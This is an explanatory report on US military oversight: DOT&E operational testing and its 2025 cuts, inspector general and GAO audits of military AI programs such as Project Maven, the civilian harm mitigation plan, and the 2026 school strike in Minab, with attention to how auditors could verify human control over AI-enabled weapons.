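The DoD Office of Inspector General blamed the authorisation problems on the chief information officer's lack of a quality-assurance process. The chief information officer's office planned to rely instead on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international accreditation standard. When the audit came out in January 2025, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved because officials had disagreed with them or had not fully addressed them.

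### A contractor can be sued

The False Claims Act can be used against contractors because they ask the government for money. The colonel who signs the training certificate for the loitering munition doesn't ask for payment. If the certificate is false, the United States can't recover damages from its own Army, and a sergeant who noticed the 15 missing names couldn't sue for a share of the damages. The Army could discipline the colonel, but only if its leaders chose to.

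The 2019 audit describes a case in which classified information remained unprotected on a contractor's commercial cloud service and webmail server for almost two years. The auditors recommended that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency consider administrative action against the contracting officer responsible for monitoring the incident. The agency's director reviewed the officer's performance and found no reason to act. That decision may have been fair, but the agency was reviewing its own employee.

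Contractors also have a stronger financial motive to exaggerate, since a good score can help them win business. Officials don't profit in the same way, although their careers may depend on fielding a weapon on time, so department certificates may be less inflated than MORSECORP's score. But MORSECORP kept a wrong score in the database for 11 months despite the risk of a lawsuit, which a program office would not face if it delayed correcting a certificate.

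The law could still apply to part of a human-control certificate. Suppose the munition's manufacturer tells the Army that operators can call off an attack within two seconds, knows from its own tests that it takes ten, and bills for the weapons anyway. One of its engineers could sue, as MORSECORP's head of security did. If an Army official knew about the tests and still put the two-second figure in the certificate, the engineer could sue the manufacturer but not the Army.

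## Independent operational testing and its reduction since 2025

An operational test could expose the manufacturer's false two-second figure even if no engineer came forward, because soldiers would try to call off attacks and testers would time each attempt. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to make such tests realistic and to get the results from someone outside the weapon's own program. Since May 2025, the office has lost about half of its civilian positions.

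### The Sergeant York gun

Before 1983, the officials trying to get a weapon into production also oversaw its testing. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created an independent testing office after reports that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross noted that the Senate had backed the office by 91 votes to 5 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They named two of the failures behind the vote, the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York.

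The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis, meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack planes. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and wanted them quickly. It let two contractors compete, allowed them to give up some requirements to lower costs, and planned only a short test that combined the engineering and operational stages.

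GAO later told Congress that a test of the Sergeant York gun begun in November 1981 indicated that the contractor had not fixed problems already known from the competition. The Army then planned a longer reliability test but abandoned it because the prototype was unacceptable. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) found that the contractor and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some reliability tests instead, which was not the normal procedure. Some of the evidence in the gun's favor therefore came from the company that had built it and the office that wanted to buy it. The Army put the gun into production despite the poor early results.

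Congress eventually made further funding conditional on Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certifying that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract", according to Time. DOT&E monitored the tests that followed, and its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". In one trial, according to Defense Media Network, it missed a hovering helicopter drone.

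Weinberger canceled the program on August 27, 1985. By then the Army had spent $1.8 billion and planned to spend another $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) quotes Weinberger as saying that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons.

Weinberger would have certified that the gun matched its contract, while Krings reported on whether it protected troops. A gun could match its contract without protecting troops, just as the P-8A could have met its primary requirements without being able to hunt submarines. The test came late, after the contractor had built about 50 vehicles. In 1986 GAO recommended that the Army settle such questions before approving even initial production under similar accelerated strategies, but closed the recommendation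 as not implemented because the program no longer existed.

### What the office can and cannot do

The services run their own operational tests, but a program on the oversight list can't begin its test until DOT&E approves the plan, as GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) explains. DOT&E's staff then observe the test and analyse the data. Before the decision on full-rate production, the director reports to the Secretary and the defense committees on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective in its missions and suitable, meaning reliable, safe and easy enough to maintain.

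In 1997 GAO examined 13 weapons and found that DOT&E had made tests more realistic and thorough, often over the services' objections. For the Javelin anti-tank missile, DOT&E required soldiers to carry the missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army replaced. For a radar aircraft, DOT&E insisted on typical crews and excluded people who had flown in the engineering tests. The same rule would be essential for testing human control, because a company engineer who has called off hundreds of practice attacks will do it much faster than a soldier still in training.

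DOT&E can't veto a purchase. It found the M1A2 tank unsuitable, partly because the turret moved without a command and the machine gun fired by accident, but the department still approved full production. The department also approved Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, although the aircraft had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria. One argument for leaving the decision to others is that a flawed weapon may still be better than the one soldiers already have.

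An unfavorable report can also lead to changes when the testers have no veto. After the finding on the M1A2, the Secretary of Defense required another operational test, which the Army had called unnecessary. The turret problem came back, so the Army suspended the test and changed the design again. Later testing showed that the tank was safe. According to GAO, test officers in the services also found it easier to voice unpopular conclusions when DOT&E separately supported them.

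### The F-35: hundreds of aircraft before the report

The F-35, a stealth fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, shows that requiring operational testing before full-rate production can have little practical effect. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the initial operational test ended in September 2023, DOT&E reported on it in February 2024, and the department approved full-rate production in March 2024. The department met the requirement, but it had already been buying the aircraft for years at what were meant to be low rates. By the end of September 2025 the American services had received 812. At most 158 of these had the new computer hardware of recent production lots, so the services had presumably received most of the other 650 or so before DOT&E reported.

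The pattern then repeated with the new hardware, whose software was so unstable that finished aircraft went into storage. The program disabled some combat functions that already worked on older aircraft, and the services agreed to accept the new aircraft without them. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with the new hardware, and that version had undergone no operational testing under a DOT&E-approved plan. DOT&E wrote that none of those delivered to the American services was combat-capable. Accepting them may still have made sense, because pilots can train in an aircraft that isn't ready to fight.

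Older aircraft had software trouble too:

- The latest update needed at least 13 versions instead of the planned three.
- In fiscal year 2025, operational testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most serious category.
- Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier software.

The loitering munition could easily have the last problem, for example if an update that trains it to recognise trucks also slowed the command that calls off an attack.

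DOT&E found that F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance database doesn't record these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them, so the official reliability figures miss some failures. A program office could similarly overstate the reliability of a munition's software if nobody logs how often human operators stop the munition from hitting the wrong vehicle.

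### The May 2025 order

Hegseth ordered the reduction of DOT&E on May 27, 2025. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It cut the civilian staff by between 63 and 76 percent, depending on the starting figure used. Defense News reported 82 civilians on the staff, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions for May 2025, and the U.S. Senate letter gives 126, citing the same GAO report. By January 2026 the number of positions had risen to 45.

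Hegseth justified the changes in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". DefenseScoop reported that the stated aim was to ensure "warfighters get what they need faster". Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the expected saving at $300 million a year, a modest sum beside the purchases DOT&E oversees. Weinberger's cancellation of the Sergeant York saved about $3 billion, so missing one such failure in ten years would cancel out the saving, even before adjusting for inflation.

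Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* that, according to sources, the decision was at least partly triggered by DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. The department could have answered such suspicions by publishing its internal review. Congress asked DOT&E to report on the reorganization's effects within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not delivered the report by May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

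More cuts may follow, as the department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would reduce DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The request appears to conflict with section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would give the office new duties for autonomous weapons.

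### Fewer staff and a shorter list

The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of this drop was not lost oversight, because some programs had finished testing, the department had canceled others, and DOT&E had merged some entries. It dropped a chemical agent detector, for example, because the design had stabilized. But DOT&E also removed programs that it decided no longer needed oversight, and it had an incentive to decide this because it had just lost most of its staff.

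Even with the shorter list, the workload grew from about three programs per civilian position before the order to nearly four after the partial recovery. Action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stores the data for DOT&E. Less senior staff now do the work of the former deputy directors, whose standing, roughly equal to a two-star general's, helped them in disputes with the services.

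The largest gap in DOT&E's oversight is on the department's faster purchasing route. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. A small armed drone could well be bought this way, and its human-control certificate might never be checked in a DOT&E-approved test.

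There is still little evidence of harm. Defense News notes that GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented defects, but no confirmed case. This is partly because a defect that testers missed may be discovered only when soldiers use the weapon. In August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe a cyber test of the department's office software, which was a minor loss. The F-35's testers carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests that fiscal year, but they had lost many of their own cyber specialists, so Hegseth's order to DOT&E may have contributed little to the shortfall.

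The smaller office has also continued to publish unfavorable results:

| DOT&E's conclusion | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36 percent) | 89 of 167 (53 percent) |
| Suitable for use in the field | 3 of 13 (23 percent) | 77 of 159 (48 percent) |
| Able to survive attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50 percent) | 40 of 132 (30 percent) |

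The 2025 numbers are too small to show whether weapons are getting better or worse, but they are good evidence that the remaining staff aren't simply approving what the services send them. They also show why a developer's own assessment isn't enough. Even in the earlier years, about half of the weapons DOT&E assessed were not fully effective or not fully suitable, although their program offices had considered most of them ready for testing.

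Outsiders now find it harder to follow this record. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to POGO (2026), which has republished the reports. That reason might justify withholding a new report that lists a weapon's weaknesses, but it is much less convincing for reports that anybody could download for years. Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) described in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. They pointed out that when DOT&E restricts a report, the law also requires it to give Congress an unclassified version that anyone may share.

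### Testing AI and autonomous weapons

In its latest annual report, DOT&E mostly describes what testers still need to judge autonomous weapons properly. They need simulated ranges where a weapon's real hardware and software can run under realistic conditions, because live tests can cover only a few situations. They also need places to fly groups of unmanned vehicles safely, with instruments to record what they do, and more experts in software and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E plans to study how recent staff reductions across the department's test organisations have affected this expertise. It has completed a task for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

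In the passage most relevant to human control, DOT&E wants testers to measure how usable a system is and how much workload, fatigue and frustration it causes operators, and says that surveys are often the only way to do this. Surveys are good for finding out whether operators felt overwhelmed, but they are a poor way to find out whether operators would have stopped a bad attack, because people don't know what they failed to notice. For the loitering munition, testers could add a bus to a simulated valley without warning and count how many operators call off the attack. An auditor could then compare that number with the colonel's certificate.

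### Does independent testing delay weapons?

Former senior defense officials said the cuts could speed up fielding at the risk of losing critical oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Complaints that oversight causes delay are much older than the order. In 1993 an advisory panel concluded that DOT&E hindered reform by promoting unnecessary oversight, and the following year the department proposed to reduce the office's authority. GAO objected that the proposal dealt with "perceived rather than documented problems", and the proposal did not become law.

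In 2015, GAO looked for documented problems, and service officials could name significant disputes with DOT&E in only 42 of the 454 programs it had overseen in the previous five fiscal years. These officials had good reason to complain, so the true number is unlikely to be much higher. GAO studied ten of the disputes in depth and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, and that only three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Resolving two of those three, over the F-35 and a Navy destroyer, added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. The third concerned how long the Navy could delay testing whether a new aircraft carrier would survive an attack.

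Operational testing comes late in a program, when little time is left to fix what it finds, so testers are easy to blame for delays. But DOT&E estimated about a decade ago that earlier testing could not have revealed roughly half of the new problems found in operational tests, because they appear only under realistic conditions. Unready software can also delay the testers. In February 2024, the F-35's operational testers stopped work on the latest update because of critical deficiencies and unstable software, and they could not resume until October, and then only in part. Skipping their tests would have put the update into service sooner without fixing the software.

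However, GAO's study counted disputes, so it doesn't show how long ordinary, undisputed tests take. It also predates the current race to build cheap drones. Six months of testing is a small delay for a ship that takes ten years to build, but if an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone could be obsolete before the test ends. Soldiers would also have gone without it in the meantime. The department has a reasonable case for giving such weapons shorter tests, repeated after each major update.

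Shorter, repeated tests are close to what GAO has recommended. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for its main purchasing routes largely failed to follow good practice, such as involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations. The department had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the U.S. Senate letter. Involving testers early takes more of their time, and each tester at DOT&E now has more programs to follow.

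## The civilian harm plan and the inspector general's 2026 evaluation

An operational test can show whether soldiers are able to call off an attack, but not how commanders will choose targets in a war. In 2022 the Department of Defense addressed those choices in a plan to reduce the harm its operations cause to civilians. In a 2026 evaluation, the inspector general examined whether the department had carried out the plan.

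### What the department promised

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) followed two reviews of American strikes in Syria. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reports that both reviews found the department had no codified policies for preventing civilian harm or dealing with its aftermath. The plan set 11 objectives. The inspector general counted 133 actions under them, with 26 due by the end of fiscal year 2022, 73 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and the last 10 by September 30, 2025.

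The plan created several new bodies:

- a steering committee under two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
- a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research, training and advice, with 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later;
- teams at the combatant commands to study the civilian surroundings of military operations;
- cells to assess reports of civilian harm;
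- red teams, which challenge planners' assumptions so that they don't mistake civilians for the enemy.

Each part of the department was to report its own progress to the steering committee. According to a footnote in the plan, the law did not require any of the actions. But Congress had ordered the department in 2018 to adopt a policy on civilian casualties, and Congress later required the Center of Excellence. The department issued the policy in December 2023 and tied it to the plan's schedule, so abandoning the plan could leave it unable to follow a policy that the law requires.

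The plan also lacked a measure of success, so the department could have completed all 133 actions without finding out whether its operations were killing fewer civilians. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024) found that parts of the department didn't know what would count as improvement, and the department rejected GAO's recommendation to set performance goals.

### How the inspectors rated the plan

The DoD Inspector General (2026) issued the evaluation, report DOWIG-2026-084, on May 13, 2026. The inspectors assessed all 133 actions. They sent questions to the steering committee, the services, the combatant commands and other organisations, and asked for supporting documents. They also visited the Center of Excellence and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside groups, including Amnesty International USA and Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths.

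The inspectors did not publish a count of completed actions. In February 2025 they considered 10 actions at risk of missing the final deadline, and thought the work on four might not fulfil the plan's intent. They rated every objective either "mostly complete" or "partially complete". The split is seven and four in the main text but six and five in the appendix.

These ratings were generous. An action counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of the responsible organisations had finished it or were on track to finish it by September 2025, so an action could get this rating even if no organisation had finished it. The evaluation's summary also describes a new database of civilian harm as on track for use in October 2025, while the appendix reports that user testing had shown it was unusable.

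By July 2025 the inspectors had changed the rating of all 11 objectives to "at risk". They explained that one or more of the responsible organisations had stopped work, which seems a stricter test than the one they used in February. The change in ratings may therefore exaggerate the decline, but by the end of September the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

### Work that officials considered finished

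According to the Joint Staff, the steering committee concluded that it had completed the first objective, its own creation, by December 2024. The inspectors rated this objective only partially complete. The committee had met seven times, but by the inspectors' account it did not assign responsibility for each action until that month, more than two years into the plan, and some entries still named only "combatant commands". The committee last met in December 2024.

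In four other cases officials had produced a document, but the inspectors doubted that it did what the plan intended:

| Purpose of the action | What officials produced | What the inspectors found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consider civilian harm in planning guidance | Updated military doctrine | A review of the policy office's own planning guidance |
| Standardise the terms for levels of certainty | The same terms across several doctrine publications | A binding rule, and the certainty required before a strike |
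| Improve reporting of civilian harm | A list of events that commands must report | Guidance on follow-up reports and their deadlines |
| Set minimum standards for assessing harm | A Joint Chiefs instruction | Standard questions and sources of information |

The Joint Staff has a good defense on the second of these. The action called for standard terms "across joint operations and intelligence doctrine", and the Joint Staff put them there. The inspectors objected that doctrine is only advice and that commanders still had no defined level of certainty for identifying a target. The Joint Staff and the inspectors can both be right. A certificate that the action was complete would have been accurate on a literal reading, but no one could have learned from it how sure a commander must be before ordering a strike.

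Progress reports were hard to verify. The plan's tracking tool let each organisation report its own progress, and an official in the policy office told the inspectors that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports and required documents as proof. It also wrote that the department had not used a tool by that name, although the inspectors had quoted from the tool's user guide. The inspectors could not settle the matter because policy officials had denied them access to the tool.

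### Before or after the cuts?

The evaluation began before the cuts to the program and ended after them:

| Date | Evaluation | Program |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Work begins | Nearly all new positions filled |
| February 2025 | First ratings | Policy office and Army propose eliminating or shrinking the Center of Excellence |
| March 2025 | Work continues | One command has largely given up its staff and functions |
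| May 2025 | Work continues | Department asks Congress to repeal the law requiring the center |
| July 2025 | Revised ratings; Joint Staff sees preliminary findings | Army has stopped funding the database |
| September 2025 | Draft report | Final deadline passes |
| May 2026 | Final report | No decision on the February 2025 proposals announced by April |

The public version of the evaluation gives no overall staff numbers. Before the cuts, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2024), an advocacy group, reported that the department had filled nearly all of 166 positions. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for CIVIC, estimates that about 10 percent of the staff remain. It reports that the Center of Excellence shrank from nearly 40 people to seven, and the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from about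 ten to one. An April letter from senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) also cites cuts of more than 90 percent at the combatant commands. These figures come from critics of the cuts, but they fit the inspectors' account of lost and reassigned personnel.

Congress provided $11.6 million for the work in fiscal year 2026, according to information CIVIC obtained. The department had earlier estimated that it needed $72.8 million.

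The program was already late when the new leadership proposed to dismantle it. At least 14 organisations had trouble hiring qualified people, and the policy office did not finish the standards for assessing allies' practices until October 2024, although the first assessments had been due in fiscal year 2023. But in February 2025 the inspectors had doubts about the deadline for only 10 actions, so it was the cuts that left the program largely inactive.

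### The recommendations and the replies

The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample guidance and training based on past incidents, and that the policy office write a plan for complying with the two laws, including the staff and tools it would need.

Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, answered that the department already complied because it had appointed the senior official that the first law requires and the Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. The inspectors rejected the reasoning behind this self-certification. They said that the law requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy as well as hold the post, and that the center has specific tasks. By Colby's reasoning, a center with seven employees would comply as fully as one with 40, regardless of how much work it did.

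The inspectors wrote only that the department "may not comply" with its policy. Just Security went further and described the report as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. The center's former head of harm assessments, however, told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. That criticism has some force, since the inspectors wrote that the center lost "large numbers" of people but did not give a figure. Still, the inspector general's office published a clearly unfavorable report even though the administration had dismissed its head in early 2025.

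There is little evidence that the evaluation changed the program. Both recommendations were unresolved when the evaluation came out. Colby promised reviews of the center by January 2026 and of the policy by the end of the year, but Just Security could not tell whether either had been completed. The Joint Staff is also supposed to make its sample materials more uniform by December 31, 2026, a modest improvement. However, ProPublica reported that ten Democratic lawmakers cited the evaluation in a July letter urging Hegseth to preserve the program.

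The report might have helped more if it had been published sooner. The department had a draft on September 30, 2025, but replied only in December and January. The final report came out in May 2026, when the United States had been at war with Iran for more than two months.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of that war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Reported death tolls range from at least 165, in an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), to 182, in Iranian state media. NPR quoted an unnamed official as saying that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, as of early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings.

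People briefed on the investigation have described how it happened. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's data labelled the building as a military target when Central Command received them. Satellite images showed that the school had play areas and its own entrances, and that a fence put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the neighbouring base. In a July letter, senators cited press reports that an analyst had noted a change at the site as early as 2019 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

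Officials have confirmed that the military used AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. No official account establishes that Maven selected the school. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the mistake to people. Officials who want to keep using Maven have a reason to prefer that explanation, but it is plausible, because an outdated label would also mislead a planner who worked without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed dozens of people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians.

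AI could still have made the mistake harder to catch by leaving less time for review. Semafor describes Maven as reducing hours or days of planning to minutes. The Decoder, relaying earlier reports, writes that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that figure is right, spending ten minutes on recent images of each target would have taken about 167 hours, a day's work for about 20 analysts. So a basic check seems feasible even at that pace, if someone assigns analysts to it.

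It is also uncertain whether the cuts contributed. Just Security argues that without the teams that studied civilian surroundings, commanders are more likely to rely on outdated data. But the wrong label apparently also went uncorrected in 2024, when the program had nearly all its staff. Those teams may have had no reason to examine a target in Minab before a war with Iran was likely. An inspector would have to find out whether they reviewed Iranian targets in 2024 and who, if anyone, did so in early 2026.

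Having a human decide to strike the school would not have prevented the error. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) identifies the missile as a Tomahawk, which flies to a target that people have chosen in advance. The senior review for autonomous weapons would therefore not normally apply to it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

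The military investigated itself through an administrative inquiry, which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered under an officer from outside the command (Reuters, 2026). That officer had some independence, but Cooper's command had directed the war and received the findings in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in mid-July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

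Cooper's testimony in May shows how losing staff affects checks for civilian harm after a strike. Asked about reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, Cooper told senators that Central Command had not looked into them. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that a weekend's review had linked only the Minab strike to American forces. That may be correct, but a weekend is very little time to review so many reports, and the command reportedly had one civilian-harm specialist left.

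### The records behind a practice

The inspectors could read the department's policies and doctrine easily enough. They had much more trouble finding out what people did:

| What the inspectors needed to know | Record or access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How the steering committee made decisions | Summaries of its conclusions | Obtained |
| | Its business rules | Not provided |
| | A chance to observe a meeting | Refused |
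| Which actions were complete | The tracking tool | Refused |
| | Supporting documents from each organisation | Obtained in part |
| How commands handled civilian harm | A common database | Never delivered |

Even full access to these records would mostly have shown whether the department had built the program, not whether it worked. The inspectors' listed methods do not include examining individual strikes. A 2021 evaluation at Central Command came closer to doing so. It found that the command and its subordinates followed the procedures for choosing and striking targets, but that their civilian casualty paperwork was incomplete, so Central Command could not show that its subordinates had followed policy.

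To audit human control over a strike like the one in Minab, an inspector would need the target's file, with the date of the latest image and any analysts' notes. The inspector would also need a log of what the software recommended, who reviewed it and for how long, and how often reviewers rejected a target. If reviewers approved 1,000 targets without rejecting any, the inspector would have good reason to test them with a few targets known to be wrong, though the approvals alone would not prove that reviewers were careless.

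Two days before publishing the civilian harm report, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and strikes targets. This evaluation may be the next opportunity to ask for such records.

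## What inspectors found when they examined military AI

The inspector general and GAO have examined the department's AI work several times since 2019. In their public reports, they checked definitions, contracts, passwords, inventories and policy documents, but not whether people controlled any use of force. The reports are still relevant to human control because auditors can't test it until they know which weapons use AI and who is responsible for them, and the department has had trouble identifying both.

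### An audit without a definition of AI

DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) began in April 2019 as a review of whether there were gaps in how the department governed, protected and owned its AI. The auditors found no department-wide rules to audit against, so they narrowed the audit to how far the department had got in writing such rules and whether AI projects protected their data from attackers.

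The auditors asked 23 parts of the department to list their AI projects and received 446 entries. The department's cost-analysis office already had a list of 456, but some of those projects had ended. The organisations were not all counting the same thing, even though the two totals were close. Congress had required a standard definition of AI by August 2019, but in March 2020 the department still had none in general use. The Army's definition covered only systems that could learn on their own. The Strategic Capabilities Office defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which could also cover analysis done in a spreadsheet.

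Even people working on the same project disagreed about whether it was AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project manager said that the missiles flew in predefined formations and that the project was about autonomy, not AI. The senior review covers autonomous weapons with or without AI, but a program office that says its missile is autonomous but doesn't use AI could skip the extra tests that Directive 3000.09 requires for AI.

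The department's chief information officer replied that a steering group had already endorsed the definition in the 2018 AI strategy, and cited a RAND study that doubted whether a single definition was feasible or useful. The auditors answered that nobody had told the organisations they visited about the steering group's decision. RAND's doubt was reasonable, since the technology changes quickly and a definition that covers everything is not useful. But an auditor needs some agreed boundary to draw a sample. When the auditors picked six projects to inspect, they had to replace some because they did not meet the legal definition of AI or held no department data.

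The military services ran four of the six projects and contractors ran the other two. Two of the four service sites did not enforce strong passwords, and one contractor did not scan its network for viruses. Six projects out of 446 are too small a sample to judge the whole department by. The Army objected that its project was not yet handling sensitive data. The Navy disputed the finding on physical security but did not respond to the recommendations.

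Still, this is the only public report on the department's AI in which inspectors themselves tested working systems. At the Marine Corps site, for example, they confirmed that computers locked after 15 minutes and checked who had used the network against the list of authorized users. Auditors could use much the same method to check who had approved a target and whether that person was trained to do so.

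### Project Maven's contracts

The department launched Project Maven in April 2017 to process surveillance video with AI. Its software finds, labels and follows objects or people in images, and the targeting system that the military used against Iran in 2026 developed from the project. DoD OIG's first evaluation of the project, completed in November 2019, is classified. DoD OIG's later public report, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), examined whether officials had supervised the project's contractors as purchasing rules require.

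The inspectors examined four contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, working from documents and remote interviews because of the pandemic. They found that officials had supervised all five properly, with weekly meetings, weekly reviews of spending and an inspection of the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. But they also found that the Maven team had never written down its procedures, which could be lost when staff left or the project changed owners. The team supplied written procedures before the report came out, and the inspectors closed their recommendation on this point. The Assistant Secretary for Acquisition agreed to consider whether other programs should copy Maven's methods.

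This was a fair result for the Maven team, but it was about contractor supervision. The inspectors' listed methods do not include measuring how often the software mistook one object for another.

One of the contractors was MORSE Corporation, apparently the same MORSECORP that reported its incorrect cybersecurity score during the inspection. The inspectors' published findings cover deliverables, spending and technical progress, not network security. A reader who learned that officials had supervised the contract according to the rules could still easily have assumed that someone had checked the company's network.

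### Plans, inventories and a late charter

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined whether the department had a full AI strategy, knew what AI it had, and had decided who was responsible for it. GAO reviewed nine strategies and plans, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. It found that the strategies did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI, and that the inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The department agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six as implemented.

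GAO closed its recommendation for a plan to complete the inventory when the department produced a roadmap with milestones. That was correct, since GAO had asked only for a plan, but the closure doesn't show whether the inventory is now complete or includes classified weapons. GAO had also recommended a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. In 2020 the chief information officer had promised the inspector general that this platform would serve as the department's central store of AI tools and data, but by September 2025 the department had stopped supporting it. GAO closed the recommendation anyway because officials had produced a roadmap and users had moved to other tools.

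The seventh recommendation, on who is responsible for what, is still open. It overlaps with DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) work on AI strategy and policy. The department created that office in 2022 by merging four organisations. The inspectors originally meant to examine how it bought and developed AI as well, but they dropped that part after finding that basic policy documents were missing. They said they would consider evaluating it later.

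The inspectors read memorandums, drafts and meeting records and interviewed officials from four offices. They found that the AI office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four defunct organisations, and the new drafts would replace or cancel only six of them. The AI office and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant and therefore about who was in charge of it.

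The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It objected that it had already sent out guidance for implementing the AI strategy in March 2023. The department did not publish the strategy until eight months later. GAO dates the guidance to March 2024, so 2023 is probably a mistake, but the inspectors repeated it in their report without comment. They accepted the finished guidance and closed one recommendation. The other, which called for the charter and a more detailed policy, stayed open.

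The evaluation may have sped up the office's work. The inspectors noted that the office had worked harder on its policies since they arrived, and Federal News Network reported that the office gave them the finished plan shortly before their report came out. The charter appeared the same month, but officials had told GAO in September to expect it by October, so it might have appeared then without the evaluation.

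The improvement did not last. In August 2025 the department reorganised the AI office and ordered a rewrite of the charter. A year later, officials told GAO that they were still coordinating the new charter and the detailed policy, and expected to finish by April 2027, almost five years after the original deadline. In November 2026 the office also became the Super Intelligence Office, as part of a wider switch in federal terminology from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Auditors will have to work out whether rules written for AI still cover everything that carries the new label.

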